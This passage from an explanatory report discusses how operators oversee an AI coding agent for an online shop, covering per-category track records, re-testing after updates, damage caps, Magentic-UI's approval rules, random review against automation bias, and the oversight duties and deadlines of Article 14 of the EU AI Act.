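The combined record hides how risky refunds are. Splitting it by type of job leaves fewer jobs in each row, though, and even 44 clean checkout changes are too few to pass the cautious version of the rule. An operator has to choose categories that are broad enough to collect sufficient jobs but narrow enough to show differences in risk.

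A new version of the model raises the same problem because it may be better on average but still fail at jobs the old one handled well. Cabrera and colleagues suggest recalculating descriptions of an AI's behaviour after each update. For a coding agent, the shop could keep a set of past jobs with known outcomes and test the new version on them before giving it the old version's permissions.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with because a short record usually contains none. If one job in 1,000 causes a $50,000 loss, that adds an average of $50 to the cost of each job, yet there is a 95% chance that 50 jobs will pass without such a loss. An operator can't realistically observe enough clean jobs to be reassured about this risk. It is better to limit the damage directly, for example by capping the total the shop can refund in an hour.

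Magentic-UI takes this approach to approvals. Its designers marked some actions, such as uploading a file, as always needing permission, and others, such as scrolling, as never needing it. A language model decides the cases in between, such as clicking a button. None of these decisions depends on the agent's record or confidence. Users in the 2025 study wanted to approve payments, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart. Needless requests could get people into the habit of clicking "yes".

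Once an engineer stops reviewing the agent's work, the record no longer includes new failures, and the agent looks better than it is. Reviewing a random one in ten jobs would keep the record accurate at an average cost of 50 cents a job. It would also reveal a decline in performance after an update, though slowly.

Performance figures can also inspire too much trust, as the speed-dating experiment showed. "96% reliable" sounds like a property of the agent, while "2 failures in 50 jobs, none of them in yen" shows how limited the record is. Better displays could also make review worth its cost even at the observed 4% failure rate, for example if linked evidence cut that cost from $5 to $3. The linked display in the Magentic-UI study saved people some time, but they still caught only 13 of 24 errors (54%), slightly below the 60% assumed here.

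### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

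The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers can find the date now in force in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law.

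Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness alone is a weak protection against automation bias, so a provider that only warned people about it would probably change little. Article 14 does not require a track record, linked evidence or any other particular display, so providers have to find out for themselves which displays help people catch errors. A coding agent that maintains an online shop would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to find this out itself.
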